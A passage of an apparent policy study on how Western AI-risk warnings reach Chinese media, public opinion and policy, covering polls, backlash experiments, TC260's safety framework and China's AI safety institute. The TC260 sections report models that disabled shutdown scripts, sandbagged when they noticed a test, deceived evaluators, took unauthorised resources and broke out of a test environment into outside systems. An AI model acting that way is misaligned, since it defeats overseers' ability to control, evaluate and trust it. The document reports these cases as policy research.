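| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

All four authors or teams expect superintelligence within a few years. None of their essays is mainly an appeal to slow down, and Aschenbrenner's is closer to the opposite. The study is therefore better evidence of how warnings reach Chinese readers than of how those readers would respond to a call for restraint.

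Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay they described, but many of these were still respectful. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he described the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat. The next day AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised his warnings faithfully and still called him "gentle and elegant".

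Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but many Chinese readers would not have learned that from the coverage. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, and most of those did so only in passing. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent, or about four articles, for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large financial site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

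Duff doubts that officials ordered these cuts, because the original essays are freely accessible in mainland China and some Chinese writers discuss the awkward passages. He thinks individual writers and editors probably made them, perhaps out of caution or because their readers are more interested in new technology than in geopolitics.

The cuts change the message considerably, whoever made them. Readers of the Wall Street News translation learn that an American executive is afraid of what AI might do, but see little sign that he also wants to hold China back. In September, *Global Times* instead led with the alleged plan to contain China. Chinese engineers and investors who get their news from technology accounts may therefore be more open to Western warnings than the state-media reaction suggests.

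But their goodwill might not last if they read the hostile passages in the originals. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study of nine items from April 2025, found similar cuts but a more mixed reception. Some writers took the forecast seriously, while others treated it as alarmism or science fiction. On Zhihu, where people seem to have read the English text, many commenters objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist, and some suspected that the report was meant to influence US policy. One complained that it was "full of anti-China sentiments". State media said much the same about Amodei a year and a half later.

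### How much the study can show

A neutral summary of a warning doesn't show that the editor agrees with it. An editor may summarise Amodei's views because readers want to know what the head of Anthropic thinks. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after publication because of the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. And a reader who becomes convinced that superintelligence is only a few years away could conclude that China should hurry.

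The sample is small, and Duff gathered it by hand. The 61 sources are probably not all independent readings of the essays, since mainstream sites regularly republish articles from big WeChat accounts. Several of the Chinese items in the 2025 study gave the length of "AI 2027" as 76 pages when it has 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another. The readership totals are also rough. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, only six had more, and the same enthusiast may be counted several times.

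Duff looked for articles about four essays, so his figures don't measure how much of Chinese AI coverage deals with risk. State-aligned media may cover it very little. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, a 2024 content analysis by Van Noort found that such media stressed national pride and optimism about AI and hardly ever presented it as a risk. Duff's sample also included few state-affiliated outlets. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The rest of the coverage came from technology and business media, bloggers and forum users.

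Duff suggests that the people who write for accounts like AI Era may influence policymakers and key employees at Chinese AI companies. He relies on Sheehan's account of how scholars and journalists carry foreign debates into regulation. This is plausible, but Duff did not measure any effect on decisions about regulations, training runs or releases. He concludes only that Chinese developers are less likely to build advanced systems without having heard that people might lose control of them.

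### What Americans tell pollsters

Western warnings also come from the general public, who have become more worried about AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five of the random-sample US surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited adults was about two to one.

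In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38 per cent were very concerned and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Because the question mentions the danger, the second group may include people who had never thought about it before the poll.

These worries don't amount to support for unilateral restraint. In a poll from the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not stop, and that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Doing both would be hard unless China slowed down too.

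American opinion is also a poor guide to Western opinion as a whole. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries it surveyed. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*. Anxiety was nonetheless high in several other Western countries, including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands.

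Of American public attitudes, opposition to data centres has the clearest practical effect. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area and 48 per cent were strongly opposed. When the *New York Times* and Siena University asked likely voters about building data centres anywhere in the country, 61 per cent were opposed, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centres, according to a count by the research firm Heatmap Pro, cited in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

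Half of the data centre opponents polled by Gallup mentioned water, electricity and other resources, and only 14 per cent mentioned dislike or distrust of AI, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. A ban on data centres may slow AI development, but most of its supporters aren't trying to make AI safer, and an official in Beijing would have little reason to see it as an offer to show restraint on AI.

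### How Chinese outlets report American opinion

Chinese outlets report the American backlash. Four articles from summer 2026, two in Chinese and two in English, give some idea of the range of coverage, but they are too few to show what is typical.

Wall Street News treated American opposition to data centres as a business risk. Li Jia's article, *美科技媒体：美国人真的、真的非常讨厌数据中心* ("US tech media: Americans really, really hate data centres"), relayed a report from the US technology outlet The Information. It warned that disputes over permits, power and water could delay projects, and that public hostility could spread to consumer products such as smart glasses. It said the industry might expand despite fierce opposition, as fracking did, or face decades of political resistance, as nuclear power did. The article ends with a notice that it isn't investment advice, which suggests it was written for investors.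 It also states that 75 per cent of Americans oppose building data centres, but the poll behind that figure asked registered voters about a facility near their own community.

AI Era came closest to passing on a warning. In June, 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), whose title says Americans have reached a consensus on AI, covered an Anthropic survey of 51,993 Americans. It led with the findings that 71 per cent wanted government to regulate AI and only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide for themselves how to develop and use it. It also reported that 27 per cent chose slowing development for safety as a way to make AI benefit people. The writer summed up the public's message as, roughly, don't just keep running, because somebody has to answer for it when things go wrong. But the writer also noted that people who use AI every day at work worry less about losing their jobs,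 and suggested as one explanation that imagined monsters are often scarier than real ones. Chinese readers could take the article as an argument for regulation or as reassurance that Americans will calm down once they use AI more.

Xinhua, the state news agency, was fairly neutral. Its *Why Americans are pushing back against AI data centers* (2026) drew on American and British newspaper reports about electricity bills, farmland, water and secrecy, and made no comparison with China. It ended with a West Virginia resident's fear that data centres would exploit her state as coal mining and logging had.

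*Global Times* presented the backlash as an American weakness. Its column *Real challenge for development of AI in US may be at home* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 39 per cent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, and argues that the real obstacle to American AI is at home and not in China. It presents China's broad use of AI in manufacturing and services as the better approach, and recommends wider adoption and fewer barriers. The column omits another result from the same poll, reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, that only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Distrust of companies would be an awkward subject for a writer recommending more AI, since Chinese readers might also distrust their own.

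Both state-media pieces appeared in English, so they show how Beijing's outlets describe American opinion to foreigners, not necessarily what people in China read about it. None of the four articles argues for slower AI development in China.

No study links Western public opinion about AI to any decision by a Chinese regulator or developer. Any effect more likely comes through what Western publics can get their own governments to do, and in that case it could easily work against restraint. An opinion article in *The Brussels Times* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 US data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It argues that China may be able to connect computing power to the grid without such opposition, and that agreeing to a slowdown now would cap Chinese development just as this advantage was becoming clearer. This is a European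 commentator's view of China's interests, not evidence of what Chinese planners think. Still, the *Global Times* columnist also saw the backlash as an American problem, and a government that expects domestic opposition to hold back its rival has less reason to offer a mutual slowdown.

### What experts in both countries have said

Articles and polls show what Chinese readers could learn about Western fears, but some Chinese experts had similar fears of their own. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements from China and the United States in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized statements by officials and by senior academics who advise them. They used a similar procedure for the United States, focusing on policymakers and testimony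 to Congress.

Experts on both sides worried about AI systems that escape human control and about an "intelligence explosion", or runaway recursive self-improvement. Scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity researcher in Guangzhou, warned in 2020 that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". His warning came three years before the pause letter, so the open letters can't have introduced the idea to China, though earlier Western writing may have.

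The Chinese and Western discussions differed over what else counts as a danger. In a 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. It also told them to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" content three times in a row or five times in a day. Chinese authorities thus treat both political content and loss of control as security problems, and a Western reader who sees only the concern about loss of control could overestimate how much the two sides agree.

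Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were very likely to find some in both countries. They did not claim to be systematic, and they can't say how common such views were. Their collection also dates from 2024, when China had no counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes.

Later work suggests that Chinese discussion of AI safety has become more specific. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how people in Chinese AI viewed and discussed safety, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks from frontier models more concretely. Neither finding shows that Western warnings caused the change. Chinese researchers may have taken the concern from foreign colleagues, but they were also building stronger models and could see some of the problems themselves.

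*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents more methodically, grading the agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. Because it was written to find subjects for talks between the two countries, it concentrates on strong and moderate agreement and covers the rest only briefly. It also found, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises, that American laboratories defined dangerous capabilities in their safety frameworks and tested for them, whereas Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not yet adopted it systematically. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had gone further than most, with risk evaluations that used some of the same methods as American and British ones.

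## What surveys and experiments find about Chinese opinion and foreign pressure

### A questionnaire on the pause letter

The warnings of a few well-known experts don't show how many of their colleagues agree. In spring 2023 a group of Chinese researchers asked people online about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and published the answers in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023). The first-named author was Zeng Yi, who signed the statement on extinction risk that May. By 4 April, six days after the letter appeared, 566 people from most of China's provinces had answered anonymously:

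- 27.39 per cent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 5.65 per cent wanted a six-month pause in all research on large models.
- 30.57 per cent opposed a pause.
- 29.51 per cent did not believe that a pause would be effective.

A third wanted some kind of pause, slightly more than the share who opposed one. The people who expected a pause to fail are hard to count as supporters or opponents, since someone can want a pause and still doubt that anyone will keep to it. One sceptic called the letter "just a show".

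Opposition to a pause was higher among AI researchers who worked on large models, at 45.71 per cent. But more than 27 per cent of them supported a pause in some form, as did a similar share of other AI researchers. Support was higher in psychology, medicine, biology, the humanities and the social sciences.

Regulation was far more popular than a pause. About 91 per cent of respondents wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services, and 83 per cent of those who opposed the pause agreed. But the question didn't say what the framework would require, so it was easy to say yes. The answers about the pause are more informative because a six-month halt has an obvious downside.

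Respondents who supported a pause worried about models that nobody can explain or control, about misuse and unemployment, and about human extinction. Opponents thought that large models do more good than harm, that a real stop was impossible, or that the technology was overrated. The researchers do not list the objection that Americans were trying to hold China back, which was the main charge in state media in 2026. This fits the view that the charge was a reaction to Amodei's terms, but it also shows that many people in China had other reasons to reject a pause.

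The percentages don't represent public opinion in China, or even the views of Chinese AI researchers, because the survey used a convenience sample, made up of whoever came across the questionnaire and chose to fill it in. People with strong views on the letter were probably more likely to respond, and 92 per cent of respondents already knew about large models. A bigger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

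The results by field are also based on very few people. The figures for those working on large models are consistent with a group of 70, of whom 32 opposed the pause. In psychology and cognitive science, the 23.52 per cent who expected large models to harm society may have been four people out of 17. The questionnaire is good evidence that some people who build large models in China were willing to support a pause in April 2023, but it is not good evidence of how many were.

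*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, quotes individual Chinese experts who warn of extinction and of models that deceive people. Like the signatures on open letters, these quotations don't show what the typical researcher thinks.

### Chinese optimism in recent polls

The Chinese public is much more positive about AI than the American public. Three international comparisons from 2025 and 2026 agree on this:

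| Source | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2025 | Benefits of AI outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Edelman, 2025 | Trust in AI | 87% | 32% |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | AI is more beneficial than harmful | Over 85% | Under 45% |

The KPMG survey covered 47 countries, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). The Edelman figures come from a news report, *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025), and the Stanford ones from Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. The first and third questions sound almost the same, yet the Chinese results differ by at least 16 percentage points. The exact level evidently depends a lot on the wording or the sample, but the gap between the countries is too large for either to explain.

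In a University College London survey, fewer than 10 per cent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would lead to fewer job openings, according to the South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs*. But many Chinese people remember losing their jobs, or seeing others lose them, in the 1990s, and an outsider may mistake their fear for optimism, according to Asterisk. Someone who rushes to learn AI tools because they are afraid of losing their job may well tell a pollster that AI is useful.

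None of these figures measures how many Chinese people would like AI to develop more slowly, because people can expect great benefits from AI and still prefer to get them later and more safely.

Optimism about AI goes together with support for regulating it. About a year after the pause letter, a survey of students at elite Chinese universities, also published by the Jamestown Foundation, found that 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. It also found that 85.3 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI and only 6 per cent did not. The students ranked AI last among possible threats to humanity's existence, but 61 per cent thought that safe AI would need cooperation between China and the United States. They aren't typical of the public, though they may later work in the laboratories and ministries. Their support for regulation by the Chinese government doesn't show that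 they would want it to accept a limit proposed by Americans.

### When American criticism backfires

Polls measure existing opinion, but the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones has run several experiments on how foreign criticism affects it. In February 2016, he randomly divided 1,200 Chinese internet users into three groups (*Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones 2018). One group read nothing. The second read that a US spokeswoman had criticised women's rights in China and said that the government must improve them. The third read the same words from an African Union spokeswoman. Everyone then said how far they agreed that women's rights in China were "not good enough".

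The American criticism backfired, reducing agreement by about 6.6 percentage points compared with the group that read nothing (0.244 on the study's normalised scale, p = 0.02). It also made people about 7.7 points less willing to sign a petition for better women's rights. The African Union's criticism had no effect.

The backlash was stronger among people with more national pride. It came from distrust of the US government's policy towards China rather than dislike of the United States. People who liked the United States reacted at least as strongly as others. Gruffydd-Jones also interviewed 100 people in public places, and many thought the United States would only say such things to attack China. Any American speaker faces this suspicion. In a survey cited in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents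 said the United States was not a friend.

At the end of the questionnaire, Gruffydd-Jones added a sentence in which the spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government rather than the Chinese people, then asked about women's rights again. The backlash disappeared (0.024, p = 0.768). He concludes that people had been defending their nation rather than the Party. That is plausible, but this part of the experiment is weaker than the rest because the same people answered the same question twice, and some may have calmed down in between. A separate group that saw only the longer statement would have ruled that out.

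He recommends that neutral states or organisations lead criticism of China, and that they target specific abuses and individual leaders. His results only partly support this, because criticism from the African Union avoided a backlash but didn't persuade anyone.

### Who hears the criticism

In ordinary life, people can skip an article that an experiment would make them read. To account for this, Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, first asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three articles they would like to read. The articles were about American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19, vaccines for foreign students in Guangzhou, and monster films. Regardless of their choice, he then randomly assigned them to read either the film article or a report in which the US Secretary of State harshly blamed China for the pandemic.

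About a third of the respondents, 397 people, had chosen the criticism. Reading it had no significant effect on them, and most of the changes were smaller than one percentage point. The others did react:

- Their satisfaction with the central government rose by 3 points and with local government by 4.8 points.
- They became 3.2 points more likely to call China the best country in the world and 5.2 points more likely to call it democratic.
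- Their opinion of China's COVID-19 policies hardly changed, perhaps because they had already lived with those policies for a year.
- Their support for independent inquiries into the authorities' early handling of the outbreak rose by 5 to 6 points.

Nationalists tended to avoid foreign criticism, although Gruffydd-Jones had mainly expected them to seek it out because nationalist newspapers print so much of it. Of those who chose the critical article, 61.5 per cent had above-average nationalism, compared with 73.6 per cent of the rest. The study probably understates the backlash somewhat, because even people who got the film article had seen the critical headline.

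The rise in support for inquiries is odd for a backlash. Gruffydd-Jones suggests that people who felt hurt by the accusation may have wanted an inquiry to prove their government right. If Chinese readers reacted the same way to claims that their country's AI is unsafe, some might support independent testing out of pride.

If these results generalise, the size of a backlash depends heavily on how the Party handles the criticism. A translated essay on a technology account mostly reaches people who want to read it, and they are unlikely to rally behind the government in response. An attack that state media push to everyone also reaches people who would rally. The Party seems to choose which criticism to publicise. Gruffydd-Jones counted at least 228 instances of foreign human-rights pressure that the *People's Daily* reported between 1979 and 2011, and found that the paper was most likely to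 report criticism from the United States, especially when relations were tense.

He therefore gives campaigners who fear a backlash the counterintuitive advice to avoid publicising their criticism widely in the target country. Advocates of pacing could do this, but they would then reach few people who don't already follow the subject.

Propaganda can also spread foreign concerns by accident. *Call Me by Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones 2025) argues that when the Party publicises racial discrimination in America, it may draw attention to human-rights norms it normally censors. Similarly, readers of a Chinese article that attacks OpenAI over escaped models learn that models can escape.

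### Could Beijing explain restraint to its own public?

If China's leaders wanted to match a foreign slowdown, they would have to explain to their people why the country was holding back. Experiments on territorial disputes suggest they could manage this. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) measured how much Chinese citizens approved of their government's performance after different kinds of official rhetoric. Weiss and Dafoe ran two national experiments with internet users between October 2015 and March 2016, as Jessica Chen Weiss recounts in Good Authority's *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*.

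People disapproved more of inaction if the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government justified present restraint by promising future success. The experiments tested Beijing's own words, not foreign criticism, so they neither confirm nor contradict Gruffydd-Jones. But they suggest that a Foreign Ministry spokesman can denounce an American proposal without making a later compromise much harder, as long as he avoids specific threats.

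For *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston asked Chinese respondents in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They found several ways leaders might make concessions more acceptable, such as invoking China's peaceful identity, accepting mediation by the United Nations, or pointing to the harm conflict would do to China's development. United Nations mediation would suit AI rather well, since Beijing already wants the UN to take the main role in governing it. The argument about development would be harder to use, because many Chinese leaders see AI as a source of growth and think a slowdown would hurt development.

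Other results are less encouraging. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined two survey experiments with a study of reactions to US naval patrols in the South China Sea. When people saw a foreign act as a provocation, they disapproved of their government if it failed to respond firmly. So if the Party persuaded the public that pacing was a plot against China, it would face more disapproval if it later agreed to pacing.

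Chinese citizens also dislike broken promises. In a series of experiments with 5,375 adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and commitments lowered approval of the government because people worried about China's reputation abroad. A public Chinese promise to slow AI development might therefore constrain the leadership a little. But people can punish a broken promise only if they know about it, and a training run is much easier to hide than a retreat in a territorial dispute.

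These studies all deal with words or with Beijing's own conduct, whereas reciprocation depends on how China responds to what another country does. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, by Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, comes closer to testing that. Its experiments, run in June 2022 and June 2023, found that Russia's invasion was associated with a modest rise in Chinese support for using military force, so a foreign example can shift Chinese opinion in the same direction. But Russia is a partner of China, and its example made people more willing to use force. An American example would have to make them more willing to hold back, even though it came from a rival.

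### From human rights to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an online experiment that was, conducted with 635 Chinese adults in April 2026. It varied whether an AI risk was visible or invisible and who provided the information, and measured trust in AI, fear of AI and how credible people found the message. The six sources were AI itself, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media and popular science influencers, none of them foreign. Adding an American executive as a source and a question about the pace of development would come close to testing directly how foreign calls for restraint affect Chinese opinion.

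Until somebody does that, how well the human-rights findings apply to AI depends mainly on whether Chinese people hear a warning as an attack on their country. The 2023 pause letter did not accuse China of anything, so it had little in common with the American statement on women's rights. Amodei's essay, which called for tighter chip controls, was much more like that statement.

Gruffydd-Jones expects less of a backlash on topics that have not become a matter of national pride, such as air pollution and corruption. AI is probably more sensitive than either, given how much state-aligned media present it as a national achievement. But most people have less settled views on AI risk than they had on COVID-19 in 2021, and he thinks criticism may have a stronger effect where people haven't yet made up their minds. That effect could be persuasion or backlash.

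The effects were also small, between 3 and 8 percentage points. He measured them within minutes, and nobody checked whether they lasted a week. Most importantly, the participants were ordinary internet users, not regulators or engineers. An official at the CAC has better information about AI than a survey respondent and has a career to protect, so these experiments are weak evidence of how officials would react to the same essay.

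### From public opinion to policy

Even a large change in public opinion would matter only if it reached policymakers, and scholars disagree about how often this happens in China. According to The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China’s International Relations Discourse*, some see popular nationalism as driving foreign policy, while others think the state manages public opinion and uses it as a tool.

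The trade war fits both accounts. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports that in 2018 the Chinese government asked the public how it should respond to Trump's tariff threats, and later justified its retaliation by saying that public opinion was on its side. The leaders may have listened to the public, or they may have wanted support for a decision they had already made.

Public opinion has a better-documented influence on domestic policy, where particular scandals have led to change. Gruffydd-Jones cites research that credits public anger over wrongful executions with driving China's restrictions on the death penalty. In one such case, the authorities executed Nie Shubin for a killing, and another man confessed to it ten years later. Protests also played a major part in ending the COVID-19 lockdowns. In both examples, people were angry about how the state had treated Chinese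 citizens, much like the outcry over delivery workers that influenced the rules on algorithms.

AI could produce a scandal of this kind, for example through mass layoffs or a serious accident at a Chinese company. The public's current optimism might then turn out to be shallow, and officials who now promote AI would have a reason to restrain it. Foreign warnings might help people make sense of such an event if they had already heard them and did not associate them with an attack on China. But job losses would more likely lead to rules on how employers use AI than to limits on training frontier models. Without such an event, Beijing has little reason to slow down or to fear that ignoring a foreign appeal would make it unpopular, because the public mostly likes AI.

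## What Chinese policy documents show about foreign influence

The Chinese public may give Beijing little reason to heed foreign appeals, but the people who write China's AI policy follow foreign work closely and draw on some of it in their documents. A policy document is in one respect better evidence of foreign influence than a press conference, because anyone can compare its wording with possible foreign sources and check which came first.

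### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan studied Chinese AI rules by breaking each finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then looking for where these had come from. This work is the basis for his funnel model, in which a change in the world passes through Party ideology, then expert debate, and finally the ministries.

Ideas can also move back and forth between these stages. In 2023 Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the expert debate and the ministries. Debate was unusually lively for China, perhaps because the subject was new and technical and no ministry had spent decades defending a position on it.

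Foreign debates mostly enter Chinese policy discussions through scholars and think tanks. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue Lan leads, has written reports on what China could learn from how other countries govern algorithms. Company researchers do some of this work too. The institute and Alibaba jointly drafted a paper on global AI governance that starts from the many laws, initiatives and reports already circulating worldwide.

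A foreign proposal is also unlikely to become regulation unless a Chinese agency has a use for it, even if many scholars have read it. The CAC has typically brought an issue to the Party's Central Committee, waited for approval, and then drafted the regulation with help from experts at institutes under other ministries. It asks other agencies to co-sign the final version, which makes them more willing to enforce it.

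Some Chinese rules have no obvious foreign source. The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms goes back to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because their algorithms weakened its control over the news agenda.

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI was a response to a foreign product, ChatGPT. China finished its rules on deepfakes on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CAC officials decided that those rules didn't suit text generators and published a draft of another regulation on 11 April 2023. The draft came out about two weeks after the pause letter, but it dealt with accurate training data, "Core Socialist Values" and filings to a government registry of algorithms, and Sheehan attributes it to ChatGPT and the public excitement that followed.

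### From a foreign experiment to a Chinese text

One passage in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 has a more recognisable foreign origin. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, the committee describes models that were told to shut down but kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Holistic News' *AI Has Learned to Lie. Can We Still Turn It Off?* describes experiments by Palisade Research in which several models did this.

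TC260 attributes its examples only to "industry reports", so the link to Palisade is inferred from the close resemblance. In the same box, TC260 mentions models that notice they are in a test, perform worse on purpose and hide what they have done. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores, which fits the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

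A Chinese laboratory may have carried some of these ideas to the committee. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a February 2026 report from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, assessed models for risks of cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. There is no evidence that TC260's drafters used the report, but it shows that a Chinese institution was testing for deception seven months before 3.0 came out. The committee could therefore have taken up the subject without an American executive raising it.

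If this reconstruction is right, the foreign influence came from a finding about how models behave. A Chinese official can accept such a finding without agreeing to any foreign proposal, since a model trained in Hangzhou might resist shutdown as easily as one trained in San Francisco. Accepting a call to slow down, however, would require China to give something up.

If the last example in the box is the Hugging Face break-in, the committee included foreign news in an official Chinese text only about two months after it was reported. The letter from American laboratory employees appeared in the same month as the break-in, so the drafters had time to respond to it as well. Yet in the framework's statement of principles, they call promoting innovation and development the "first priority".

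### Loss of control in three editions

TC260 has published a new version of its AI safety framework every September since 2024. In the introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee described the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, companies and others. According to a summary by the legal scholar Wen Yuheng on the Korean site OhmyNews, version 1.0 concentrated on risks in the technology and its uses, version 2.0 added wider effects on jobs and ethics, and version 3.0 turned to robots and to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

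The framework has covered loss of control since its first edition. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* summarises the scenario as advanced AI that obtains resources, replicates itself and seeks power. The 2025 edition, version 2.0, mainly added detail. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it added an appendix on trustworthy AI that listed human control first. People were to keep the final say at critical stages, and developers were to build "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of that edition's most important updates.

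Deception became much more prominent in 2026, although TC260 had already told companies in a separate 2024 document to be careful with models that can deceive people. In 3.0 the committee lists deception among the risks inherent in models. It says a model pursuing a goal may obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, conceal its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. OhmyNews lists the cases of models that cheated on evaluations and refused to shut down as new to this edition.

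The preface to 3.0 mentions recursive self-improvement, which does not appear in Sheehan and Singer's account of 2.0. TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether the "speed and direction" of progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. This is the closest the committee comes to the argument for pacing, but the preface recommends only attention and vigilance.

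The wording therefore suggests that different parts of the text have different sources. The passages on deception and escape draw on experiments and incidents, most of them probably foreign. The concern about self-improvement may come from Western researchers, though Chinese scientists had warned about it by 2024 and the Shanghai laboratory was testing for uncontrolled AI research. The influence of appeals for a slowdown is the hardest to find.

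Other parts of 3.0 serve Chinese aims that no Western signatory would share. TC260 classes foreign export controls as an AI safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. It criticises closed models, which the leading American companies sell, because their makers design the safety rules alone and outsiders can't easily check them. According to OhmyNews, the framework's concerns also include threats to the state's ideology, and an appendix refers to a right not to be forced to take sides. Asking TC260's experts to support pacing together with tighter chip controls therefore means asking them to accept a risk listed in their framework as a safety measure.

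The first two editions came with official English translations, which suggests that foreigners were among the intended readers. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Officials released it during a domestic cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the first edition had already led to Chinese standards. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the passages on loss of control probably serve more than a diplomatic purpose. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors to 2.0, and Xinhua lists companies among those that worked on 3.0, so at least some developers know the warnings well.

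### A counterpart to foreign safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best-documented case of China adapting a foreign idea. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents.

A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s, and some of them signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023. That November, Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park despite considerable controversy. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the summit. Singer and colleagues argue that AI safety became a legitimate policy issue in China, though still secondary to growth, because senior Chinese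 figures took part in such statements and meetings.

The next steps were slow. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to say they would like a Chinese institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some put up websites claiming to represent it. In September, Zeng Yi showed the United Nations a slide naming a Chinese research network of this kind. The official launch came in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

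The launch document reflects the foreign model. It describes the work of safety institutes around the world as evaluation, research and standard setting, which closely matches the three functions Britain gave its institute in 2023. It also calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.

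China borrowed the idea of an AI safety institute without most of the staff and funding. The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, though some members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI, test models independently. Its website at the time seemed to exist only in English. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

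Singer and colleagues think the founders are sincerely worried but that the government backed them largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. The Chinese group's launch document supports the founders' sincerity, because it kept catastrophic risk in when foreign governments were losing interest in the subject. By early 2025, newer institutes in France and India did not mention keeping advanced AI under control when they announced their plans, and in Paris the US vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

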